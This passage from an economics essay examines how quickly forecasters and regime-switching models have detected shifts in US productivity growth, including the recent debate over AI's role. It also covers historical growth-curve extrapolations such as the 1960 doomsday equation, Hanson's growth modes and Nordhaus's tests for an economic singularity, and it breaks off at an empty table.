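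Correct data would have removed the 1997 dip and much of the 2000 jump in the rule's estimate, but the rule would still have been slow. On revised data, the estimate rises only from 1.5 per cent in 1996 to 1.8 per cent in 1999, when the trend was already close to 3 per cent. The rule's low gain causes most of that delay.

Edge and colleagues also argue that slow recognition shaped the boom of the late 1990s. In their model, if everyone recognises a rise in trend growth at once, employment and investment fall sharply. Interest rates rise immediately, leaving firms with more capital than they want at those rates. If people instead think the productivity gains are temporary and learn only gradually that they will last, employment and investment boom for years, as they did then.

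Forecasters were also slow to see the end of the boom. Kishor uses the survey's median rather than its average, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table. The median ten-year forecast stayed at 1.5 per cent from 1992 to 1998, but growth over the ten years after each forecast was between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent. Even 1.5 per cent was optimistic at the time, since the published average for the ten years to 1996 was 0.7 per cent. Forecasters had raised the median to 2.5 per cent by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and growth then fell to 1.3 per cent.

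In 2023, in the first survey after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, they lowered it to a low of 1.3 per cent. It began to rise a year later and was 1.8 per cent in early 2026.

### A model built to detect the shifts

Kahn and Rich tried to detect shifts sooner by looking beyond productivity. Their starting point was a circular argument in the debate of the late 1990s. Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, because output seemed to be above its sustainable level. But he had estimated that level by assuming that trend growth had not risen. If he had assumed faster trend growth, his estimate would have been higher, and less of the acceleration would have looked temporary. The productivity figures were consistent with either assumption.

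This is why their model also uses pay and consumption. Consumption is useful because households that expect lasting gains in income have a reason to spend more straight away. Capital per hour would be less suitable because, in standard growth theory, a change in the growth rate shifts the ratio of capital to output but not the ratios of pay and consumption to output.

The version of the model that the Cleveland Fed published in 2025 has a low regime, in which growth averages 1.3 per cent a year, and a high regime, in which it averages 3.0 per cent. With hindsight, it places the American economy in the low regime from 1973, in the high regime from 1997 to 2004, and in the low regime again from 2005.

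The Cleveland Fed reran the model on the figures available each August to see how soon it would have detected the last two shifts. The estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with full hindsight. It fell distinctly in 2006 and matched the hindsight estimate by 2007. In both cases, recognition took about two years.

That lag runs from the dates the model itself assigns to the shifts. Economists often place the start of the revival in the mid-1990s, which would make the lag about four years. Kahn and Rich's original 2003 paper found a fairly high probability of a switch only once it used data to the end of 1999. Those data came out in early 2000, when the Council and the survey made their own large revisions. The model would therefore have detected the 1990s revival at most months before the forecasters did.

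Kahn and Rich also designed the model after the revival, when they already knew what it should find. The 2005 slowdown is a fairer test because a version of the model existed by then. The model still showed that slowdown in June 2018, when the New York Fed published an update titled *Productivity Remains in Decade-Long Growth Slump* (2018).

The model's early signal in 1997 was correct, but it has also given several false alarms, mostly around turning points in the economy such as the recession of 2007–2009. Its readings in the mid-1980s and early 1990s were ambiguous. In 2021 it indicated a shift to high growth because the pandemic had caused extreme swings in employment and productivity, but that signal was fading by 2022.

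### How a data revision produced a signal

In the last three quarters of 2023, American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but the model still indicated low growth as late as August 2024. In September 2024, statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2018. With those revisions and new figures for the third quarter, the model's estimated probability of the high-growth regime rose from below 5 per cent to 41 per cent, according to the Cleveland Fed.

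The revision added only 0.21 points to annual productivity growth since the third quarter of 2019, which by itself should have had little effect on the probability of high growth. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3.9 points around either regime's average, and one regime lasted throughout, adding 0.21 points to each of twenty quarters multiplies the odds of high growth by about 1.6. Raising the probability from 5 to 41 per cent requires the odds to rise thirteenfold.

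Statisticians also raised growth in consumption per hour by 0.28 points and in real hourly pay by 0.35 points, and the Cleveland Fed thinks these revisions may have influenced the result more than the revision to productivity. The signal therefore depended on small revisions to three related series. These series could share errors, and statisticians may revise them again.

Relying on wages could become a weakness if AI changes how income is divided, because the model assumes that pay keeps pace with productivity in the long run. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent and productivity by 2.1 per cent, while labour's share of output fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947. If a technology raised output but most of the gains went to owners of capital, wage growth would be weak, which in the model is evidence against an acceleration.

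### Two probabilities for the same economy

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster applied another regime-switching model to American data to the end of 2025. They ran it separately on labour productivity and on TFP, which they adjusted for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment. The estimated probability of high growth was 57 per cent based on labour productivity and 21 per cent based on TFP.

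The Cleveland Fed's earlier figure of 41 per cent came from a different model with different data, so these three numbers do not form a series. The 57 per cent figure is only slightly better than an even chance, so the evidence does not point strongly to a new regime.

The two readings differ because investment can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, by increasing the capital available per hour worked. Economists call this capital deepening. With a capital share of one third, labour productivity grows one percentage point faster if capital per hour grows three points faster. American firms have been buying computing equipment and building data centres on a very large scale while hours worked have hardly grown, so capital per hour has risen. The extra productivity growth lasts only as long as capital per hour keeps growing at the faster pace.

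Abdelrahman and Foerster nevertheless see grounds for "cautious optimism", because the two measures also diverged in the 1990s. From about mid-1996, labour productivity grew faster than TFP, and the gains in TFP became clear only later. They reran their model with data ending in 1997 to see what it would have shown then. The estimated probability of high growth was rising on both measures and was higher for labour productivity, but neither result established that high growth had begun. The rerun also used data that had been revised since 1997, so the evidence available at the time was even less clear.

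The comparison shows that today's mixed signals are compatible with the start of a boom, but not how likely a boom is, because Abdelrahman and Foerster chose a period they knew had ended in one. A fuller test would rerun their model with data ending in the mid-1980s, the early 1990s and 2021, when Kahn and Rich's model wavered or gave a false alarm, and count how often a similar pattern appeared but no boom followed.

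### American productivity since 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the newest figures, its estimate for the third quarter, on 5 November 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the main results, and *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, in the Polish business newspaper Parkiet, gives the revised figures for 2024 and 2025. The table adds some earlier estimates, all for businesses outside farming.

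| Period | Labour productivity growth | When estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Last three quarters of 2023 | 3.6% at an annual rate | By January 2025 |
| 2024 | 3.2% | November 2026 |
| 2025 | 2.3% | November 2026 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% at an annual rate, 2.9% over the year | May 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% at an annual rate, later revised to 2.1% | Revision in November 2026 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% at an annual rate, 2.1% over the year | November 2026 |

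Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, called the first quarter's productivity growth of 2.9 per cent a strengthening revival. Two quarters later, growth over the year had fallen to 2.1 per cent. The headline figure of 3.6 per cent is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, so it is weak evidence of the trend.

A longer comparison is more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. If annual noise is 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, an average over six and three quarter years has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference of 0.7 points is only 1.2 standard errors. If growth continued at the same rate, the difference would not reach two standard errors until about 2038. This calculation does not account for the exceptional swings of the pandemic.

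Under the Kalman rule, a forecaster who started with the survey's 1.3 per cent and applied a gain of 0.115 to the revised growth figures for 2024 and 2025 would also have raised the estimate modestly, to 1.5 and then 1.6 per cent. The rule described how earlier professional forecasters revised their estimates, but today's have gone slightly further, to 1.8 per cent. If the trend has risen by the half point they now assume, confirming the rise at two standard errors would take 36 years using annual figures alone.

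### Has AI raised productivity growth?

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the J-curve paper, argued in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, explains that his argument began with revised employment figures, in which statisticians cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was passing from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

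Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Even on his figures, growth in 2025 was less than one standard deviation above the old average, and the official figure is now 2.3 per cent. The revised data also fit his account of the timing poorly. Growth was 3.2 per cent in 2024, when by his account firms were still investing, and slower in 2025, when the returns on that investment were supposed to begin.

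One alternative explanation is weak hiring. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (May 2026) attributed the strong figures mainly to arithmetic, since output had kept growing while employment had not. In the year to the third quarter, output rose by 2.3 per cent and hours by only 0.2 per cent. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that American GDP rose by 2.1 per cent in the four quarters to mid-2026, close to the San Francisco Fed's estimate of 2 per cent for trend growth.

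The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why firms could produce more without additional hours. AI might be the reason, or firms might be working their existing staff and machines harder than they can sustain. In *A Quick Caution in the Productivity Data*, a note for the research firm 22V, Williams (2026) uses the San Francisco Fed's data to attribute recent productivity growth to capital deepening and to an unsustainably intensive use of labour and capital. If that is right, productivity growth should fall once firms start hiring again or demand weakens.

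Investment demand is another possible explanation. GSFM argued that much of recent GDP growth came from spending on AI equipment, which adds to output but requires little labour. This can raise average productivity even if nobody works more effectively. Suppose 100 workers produce one unit each, and an investment boom creates one more job in an industry where each worker produces five units. Output per worker rises by about 4 per cent, although the original 100 workers produce no more than before. The increase disappears if the boom ends and that job is lost.

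Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, likewise thinks that AI investment rather than productivity has been supporting the American economy. Some technology firms may be an exception. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communications rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and took this as a sign that AI was already contributing a great deal. Brown acknowledged that some of the earlier job losses reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic.

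Recovery from the pandemic may explain more of the improvement. Supply chains returned to normal, which gave efficiency a one-time boost. The Barclays economists Millar and Giannoni (2026), in *Productivity*, attributed much of the recent strength to the economy's return to normal and to quirks of measurement. In Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026), Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM gave a different explanation. He thinks companies invested in automation during the pandemic's labour shortages and that these investments are now raising productivity. If so, the gains are real and may last, but AI did not cause them.

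The timing of the rise in productivity growth suggests causes older than generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the rise predates current AI systems. They find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far because most firms use it lightly or not at all, but they expect the effect to become large and persistent. In February, the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026) had reached a similar assessment of the research to date and suggested that it might be too early to see results.

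These explanations can all be partly true, and none rules out a lasting shift. Automation from the pandemic years could have raised the trend before AI had any effect, and AI could raise it further. There is therefore better evidence that productivity growth has increased than that AI increased it.

The Federal Reserve has to set interest rates before anyone can settle whether productivity growth has shifted. In November 2026 its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average, as the Associated Press reported in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). Before his appointment he had argued that such gains could justify lower interest rates. Three days after Warsh's speech, the vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might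 relieve the pressure only "in the future". The Fed seemed likely to raise rates in December, according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

In the 1990s the Fed refrained from raising rates despite strong growth because its officials believed that technology had raised the economy's capacity, and revised data later supported that view. In the 1970s, however, policymakers overestimated the economy's capacity.

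## Can long-run growth curves date the next transition?

Some writers have tried to predict shifts much larger than those in American productivity growth by fitting a curve to centuries or millennia of history and extending it forwards. None of their dates has yet proved right, although some are still in the future. The curves also imply different amounts of warning. Signs of a smooth acceleration should be visible for decades, but if growth moves in jumps, there may be only a year or two between the first clear sign and an economy that doubles annually.

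### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in *The Education of Henry Adams*, in a chapter dated 1904. His main evidence was his rough estimate that the useful power the world obtained from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is steady growth of about 7 per cent a year, so it does not show acceleration.

In a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams proposed that history accelerates, with each phase lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, until 1917. A final phase of about four years would take human thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025, which has also passed.

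The law has a basic flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If time is measured in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months and the electric phase 60 months, or five years, and history reaches its limit in 1905. If it is measured in decades, the limit falls in 1978.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". As Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, they used 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Their curve was:

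N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit. The date has a margin of error of about five years.

The equation rests on the idea that people help one another to survive. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains that exponential growth requires no contact between people, because if two separate populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, so does their total. But if people copy one another's inventions, a larger population has more to copy, and its growth rate can rise with its size. In von Foerster's formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

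The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.3% |
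| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

Population growth fell below the formula's prediction long before population size did. Growth peaked in the 1960s, although the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that nobody knew this at the time. By about 1975 the growth rate was lower than the formula's, but the population was then 13 per cent larger than the formula predicted. Population size did not fall below the prediction until around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

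Anyone who judged the equation by population size would therefore have trusted it for about thirty years after growth peaked. Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that the equation outperformed most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Demographers who studied births recognised the change sooner. In 1978, roughly fifteen years after the peak in growth, Amy Tsui and Donald Bogue described a decline in fertility across much of the world. Even this recognition came late, partly because China, then the most populous country, held no census between 1964 and 1982.

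The curve failed because the population had grown mainly through falling death rates, especially among children, and death rates can't fall indefinitely. Parents then chose to have fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the reduction that von Foerster and his students had recommended to prevent doomsday. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

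It is unclear how seriously they meant the date. MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article with a straight face and never wrote about human population again.

Similar curves give very different dates. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a hyperbola to world output from the year 1000 to 1955. The curve becomes infinite in 1972, but actual growth had begun to fall behind it by about 1955. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) obtained a date of 2004 from estimates of output going back two million years. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) obtained 2052, plus or minus ten years, from population, output and financial indices. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes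 that statistical error makes a reliable date almost impossible to estimate.

### From population to ideas and back

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would produce von Foerster's curve. Each person has some chance of discovering something useful, and everyone can use the discovery. Technology A therefore grows at a rate proportional to the population L:

growth of A = q × L

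Better technology also feeds more people. In a poor society with a fixed amount of land, the population rises until the wage is back near subsistence. In the wage formula from the section on the Industrial Revolution, a constant wage means that A must grow α times as fast as L, where α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. Hence:

growth of L = (growth of A)/α = (q/α) × L

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is almost exactly von Foerster's equation.

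Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population for most of history. *Phase transitions and AGI* also describes a natural experiment he used to test the theory. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. The theory predicts faster technological progress where more people lived, and by 1500 the more populous regions did have more advanced technology. This is good evidence that population affects technology, but there are too few regions to estimate how strong the effect is, and a date for the next transition depends on its strength.

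The feedback weakened in the last century or so, when people in most of the world began to have fewer children as they became richer. *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that AI able to replace human labour could restore it, because machines could serve as the additional researchers that population growth no longer supplies. This is a reason to expect acceleration if such AI is developed, but dating the acceleration would require predicting when that will happen.

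Models in which population and technology reinforce each other do not always reach infinity. Roodman describes a 1988 example by the demographer Ronald Lee. Its solutions are double exponentials, which never become infinite.

Roodman's own model adds chance to his growth law from the first section. In simplified form, where y is world output:

growth of y = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for depreciation and other outside influences. Shocks have lasting effects because output determines later growth, so an epidemic that delays an invention can change the path for centuries. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 10^(−69).

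That tiny probability is correct only if the model is right. Roodman reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should if the model described the randomness correctly. The historical record is therefore smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because scholars filled gaps in it by interpolation.

The world economy also seems to have fallen behind Roodman's curve. Without shocks and depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, with B at 0.55, about 50 years remained in 2019, so output would become infinite in about 2069. For that to happen in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5 per cent.

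Roodman takes the result to mean that output could rise enormously, though not infinitely, with AI as the most plausible cause, or that it could collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He considers the world economy less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson starts from similar data but describes history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. Each new mode begins as a small part of the economy and comes to dominate because it grows faster. His preferred model has three modes.

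| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Total growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 590-fold by 2000 |

The model fits better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent. But it has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

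The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is shorter than any the world economy has had. Hanson explains that output was doubling only every 15 years or so when he wrote because the transition from farming was so gradual that it was only about half complete. If he was right, growth should have kept speeding up after 2000, but output took about 19 years to double.

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones. If it speeds up growth by as much as they did, output will double every one to three weeks. The date depends on what stays constant between modes. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If each lasts for a similar number of its own doublings, it should arrive in 2067 or 2075. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson had predicted a doubling time of between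 one month and four years.

Hanson also tested how well the models would have predicted the twentieth century from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the century. A simpler model with four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the transition to industry in 2060 rather than 2020. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. A harder test would use only data up to 1700, before the industrial mode was visible.

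Hanson's best-known estimate of the warning time is in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. If the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, the economy will start to double annually within three years of "a noticeable departure from typical fluctuations". Two years later it might be a million times larger. If the transition is as sudden as the one to farming seems to have been, there will be even less warning.

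The May 2000 version of the growth-modes paper does not estimate how long a new growth mode would take to make output double annually, but one of its examples allows a rough check of the later estimate of three years. In the example, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value, up from less than 0.4 per cent the year before. The effect therefore grows at least fifteenfold in a year. If it grows that much in each of the next two years, output will be doubling annually by about 2043, which is consistent with the later estimate.

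However, the first "noticeable" change is far too small to detect in practice. It would raise a growth rate of 4.6 per cent by 6 per cent of its value, or 0.3 percentage points, which is well within normal variation. The growth rate would rise by about 4 points the next year, which would stand out, but annual doubling would be about to begin by the time statisticians published the figure.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* objects to assuming that every jump will be equally large, since an endless series of equal jumps would itself lead to infinite growth in finite time. On the 2008 figures, farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. If the next factor is again a quarter of the previous one, growth will speed up 15-fold and output will double every year rather than every few weeks. The essay expects this transition to take about a decade. The two past jumps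 are compatible with either a constant or a shrinking factor.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) charts events instead of output, from the formation of the Milky Way to the personal computer. The charts plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the first of the two happened. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, which seems to show that important events are coming ever faster. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate extrapolation of computing power.

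The pattern could appear even if history had not accelerated, because people remember and record recent events in more detail. Suppose an important event happens every ten years for ten thousand years, and a historian chooses nine events from each of three periods: 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, 1,000 to 100 years ago, and 100 to 10 years ago. The average gap between the chosen events falls from 1,000 years to 100 and then to 10, although events happened at a constant rate.

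Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, to reduce the risk of bias. This guards against one author's eccentric choices, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and so shared a bias towards recent events. In 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern, with events converging on about 2040, and suggested that it might only reflect how people allocate memory to the past. Lists written in earlier centuries would provide a better test, because if a list from 1750 also shows events crowding towards its own date, the acceleration is at least partly an illusion.

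### Long waves

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed that capitalist economies move in waves of roughly fifty years. His data on prices, wages, interest rates and production in Britain, France and the United States went back to the late eighteenth century, so they covered only about two and a half waves. He also removed a trend from many of the series and smoothed them with nine-year averages. In 1927 Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute, showed that averaging random numbers in this way can produce convincing waves.

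The economist Carlota Perez linked such waves to technology in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She dates the start of each revolution to a single event:

| Event | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1771 | – |
| Trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive | 1829 | 58 |
| Carnegie's steelworks in Pittsburgh | 1875 | 46 |
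| Ford's Model T | 1908 | 33 |
| Intel's microprocessor | 1971 | 63 |

The average gap between revolutions is 50 years, which would put the next one in 2021. But the individual gaps range from 33 to 63 years, so the same method allows any date from 2004 to 2034.

The starting dates also become clear only afterwards. Intel designed its first microprocessor for a Japanese maker of desk calculators, and an observer in 1971 would have had to pick it out from many other promising inventions. Anyone who chooses the starting events later can shift the dates by a decade to make the intervals more regular. Even if the waves are real, they mark only when new leading technologies arrive. Average growth could be the same in every wave, so a new wave would not imply an acceleration.

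### Is the ancient record good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy, questions whether the data can support any of these curves. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. His main objection is that scholars guessed many of the early population figures, often with the help of theories about how populations grow. The output figures are even less independent, because the economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson uses, derived early output from population by assuming a fixed relationship between population growth and income per person.

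Changing one uncertain population estimate can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. According to the historical atlas that Kremer used, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average annual growth rose from 0.037 per cent before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent afterwards. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, one and a half times as large, growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent. Other published estimates for that year reach 300 million or more.

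Garfinkel also cites radiocarbon evidence, which uses the number of dated remains as a rough measure of population. It suggests that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. If regions sped up at different times, the world total could follow a smooth curve even if growth jumped in each region. Among the alternatives to smooth acceleration, Garfinkel thinks the most likely is that growth within each era was irregular but stayed below some upper limit, which would mean that Hanson's steady growth modes are also too simple.

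Roodman replied that exact proportionality matters little, since any B above zero still leads to infinity. He also argued that no one can say which curve fits better without a model of the random errors, which most authors in this debate do not provide. But he accepts that growth may come in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was.

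Paul Christiano favours smoother acceleration but agrees that the data are too weak to show whether growth was already speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks only the change from hunting to farming has an obvious reason to produce a jump, because the supply of farmed food could increase quickly while the supply of foraged food did not. For later changes, he sees many possible causes and no convincing reason to single out a few. He also thinks a model with several growth modes should start with a lower probability because it has more adjustable parameters.

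Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on Roodman's projection, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that Garfinkel's criticism only somewhat weakens the case for explosive growth. He reasons that if history consists of jumps, there may be another one, and that Hanson's extrapolation also implies dramatic growth within about a century. He concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the jumps to follow a regular pattern.

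In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) also describes growth as changing in jumps. He finds that TFP usually rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, the percentage growth rate gradually falls. The gaps of 180 and 100 years are not a useful basis for dating another increase.

How likely another transition seems depends on whether one measures the time between transitions in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in 10,000 years suggest a chance of about 2 per cent per century. But by Hanson's 2008 count, the hunting era lasted about nine doublings and the farming era seven, so a transition came about every eight doublings. If output doubles every 15 years, eight doublings take 120 years, which implies a chance of more than 50 per cent per century. Davidson describes an "ignorance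 perspective", which assigns explosive growth some probability simply because growth has increased greatly before and nobody fully understands why. This view justifies watching for a transition, but it can't be used to date one.

### How much warning each view implies

The next table compares smooth acceleration with Hanson's jump in the years before output starts to double annually. The smooth path uses Roodman's B without shocks, and the jump extends Hanson's example for 2041. Growth rates are compounded continuously, so annual doubling is a growth rate of 69 per cent.

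| Years before annual doubling | Smooth acceleration | Hanson's jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 24% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 69% | about 69% |

If growth accelerates smoothly, it will reach twice its present rate about 22 years before the world economy starts doubling every year. Growth that fast would be far outside normal variation, so even slow statistical methods would detect it in time. Growth is not that fast today, so if the acceleration is smooth, annual doubling is still decades away.

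If growth moves in jumps, ordinary growth today provides almost no reassurance, because the figures look normal until a year or two before the change. An observer would have to look for the new mode while it is still a small part of the economy. A sector that makes up 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year adds only about 0.1 points to total growth, which nobody would notice in the national accounts. Five years later it makes up about 3 per cent and adds about 3 points, so someone who had identified the sector at the start would have had five more years of warning.

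Hanson points to scientific journals as a possible precedent. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The whole economy did not grow that fast until the twentieth century. But he also notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, and almost all of them slow down before they change the overall growth rate.

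## Which economic indicators would show a break, and what do they show now?

A fast-growing sector speeds up the whole economy only if its share of the economy keeps rising. William Nordhaus modelled how computing might do this and derived six tests. On American data up to about 2015, four of the tests gave no clear sign of an approaching break, and two pointed to one about a century away. Stanford University launched a tracker in 2026 that applies a revised set of indicators to newer data. In July 2026, six of its twelve indicators pointed towards a transformation, but growth in output and productivity did not.

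### When cheaper computing speeds up growth

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) divides the inputs to production into "information capital" (computers and software) and everything else, which it treats as labour. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other. If capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ per cent more capital per worker.

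Suppose the relative price of capital halves. If σ is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much capital per worker, and their spending on capital rises by 19 per cent relative to their spending on labour. If σ is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13 per cent. Computers then become a smaller part of the economy as they improve, as lighting did. (In the production function from the first section, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity above one means that ρ is positive.)

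The capital share matters because it determines how much better computers add to growth:

output growth = capital share × (improvement of capital + growth of capital) + labour share × growth of labour

In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective each year and labour is constant. The table shows the same calculation for an economy that starts with a capital share of 20 per cent and growth of 2.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that firms invest a constant fraction of output and that capital doesn't wear out.

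| Year | Capital share | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 29% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 41% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 60 | 56% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| 80 | 72% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 89% | 36.4% | 29.1% |

As capital improves, its share rises, so the yearly improvement of 10 per cent applies to a larger part of the economy. Firms also invest some of the extra output in new capital, which raises growth further. Output accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate. If σ were one, the capital share would stay at 20 per cent and growth at 2.5 per cent. If σ were below one, the capital share and growth in output per person would both fall towards zero.

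The growth rate has no upper limit in this model, but output never becomes infinite. Output eventually follows a path like the double exponential in the first section. Wages always grow 80 per cent as fast as output, so workers become much richer while their share of income approaches zero.

Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, this happens when the capital share passes 80 per cent. In the table's example, growth passes 20 per cent in about year 86, when the capital share is 78 per cent. The date depends heavily on the starting values. In Nordhaus's own run, it takes about 70 years for growth to pass 200 per cent a year.

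Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could cause an acceleration by shifting their spending towards products that improve quickly. He compared prices and spending in up to 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from such products, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift towards them could raise total growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

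### Nordhaus's six tests

In the 2015 version of the paper, Nordhaus tested whether the prices of capital goods were falling faster and whether wage growth was rising, and found neither. The price of capital relative to wages fell by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s but by only 0.5 per cent from 2000 to 2012, and wage growth in private business slowed from 2.6 to 1.5 per cent. His 2017 revision replaced these two tests with one for the elasticity of substitution and another for hidden productivity gains, and the published paper, Nordhaus (2021), kept the new list of tests. The table gives the results of the 2017 revision.

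| Test | Expected before a singularity | American data | Verdict | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
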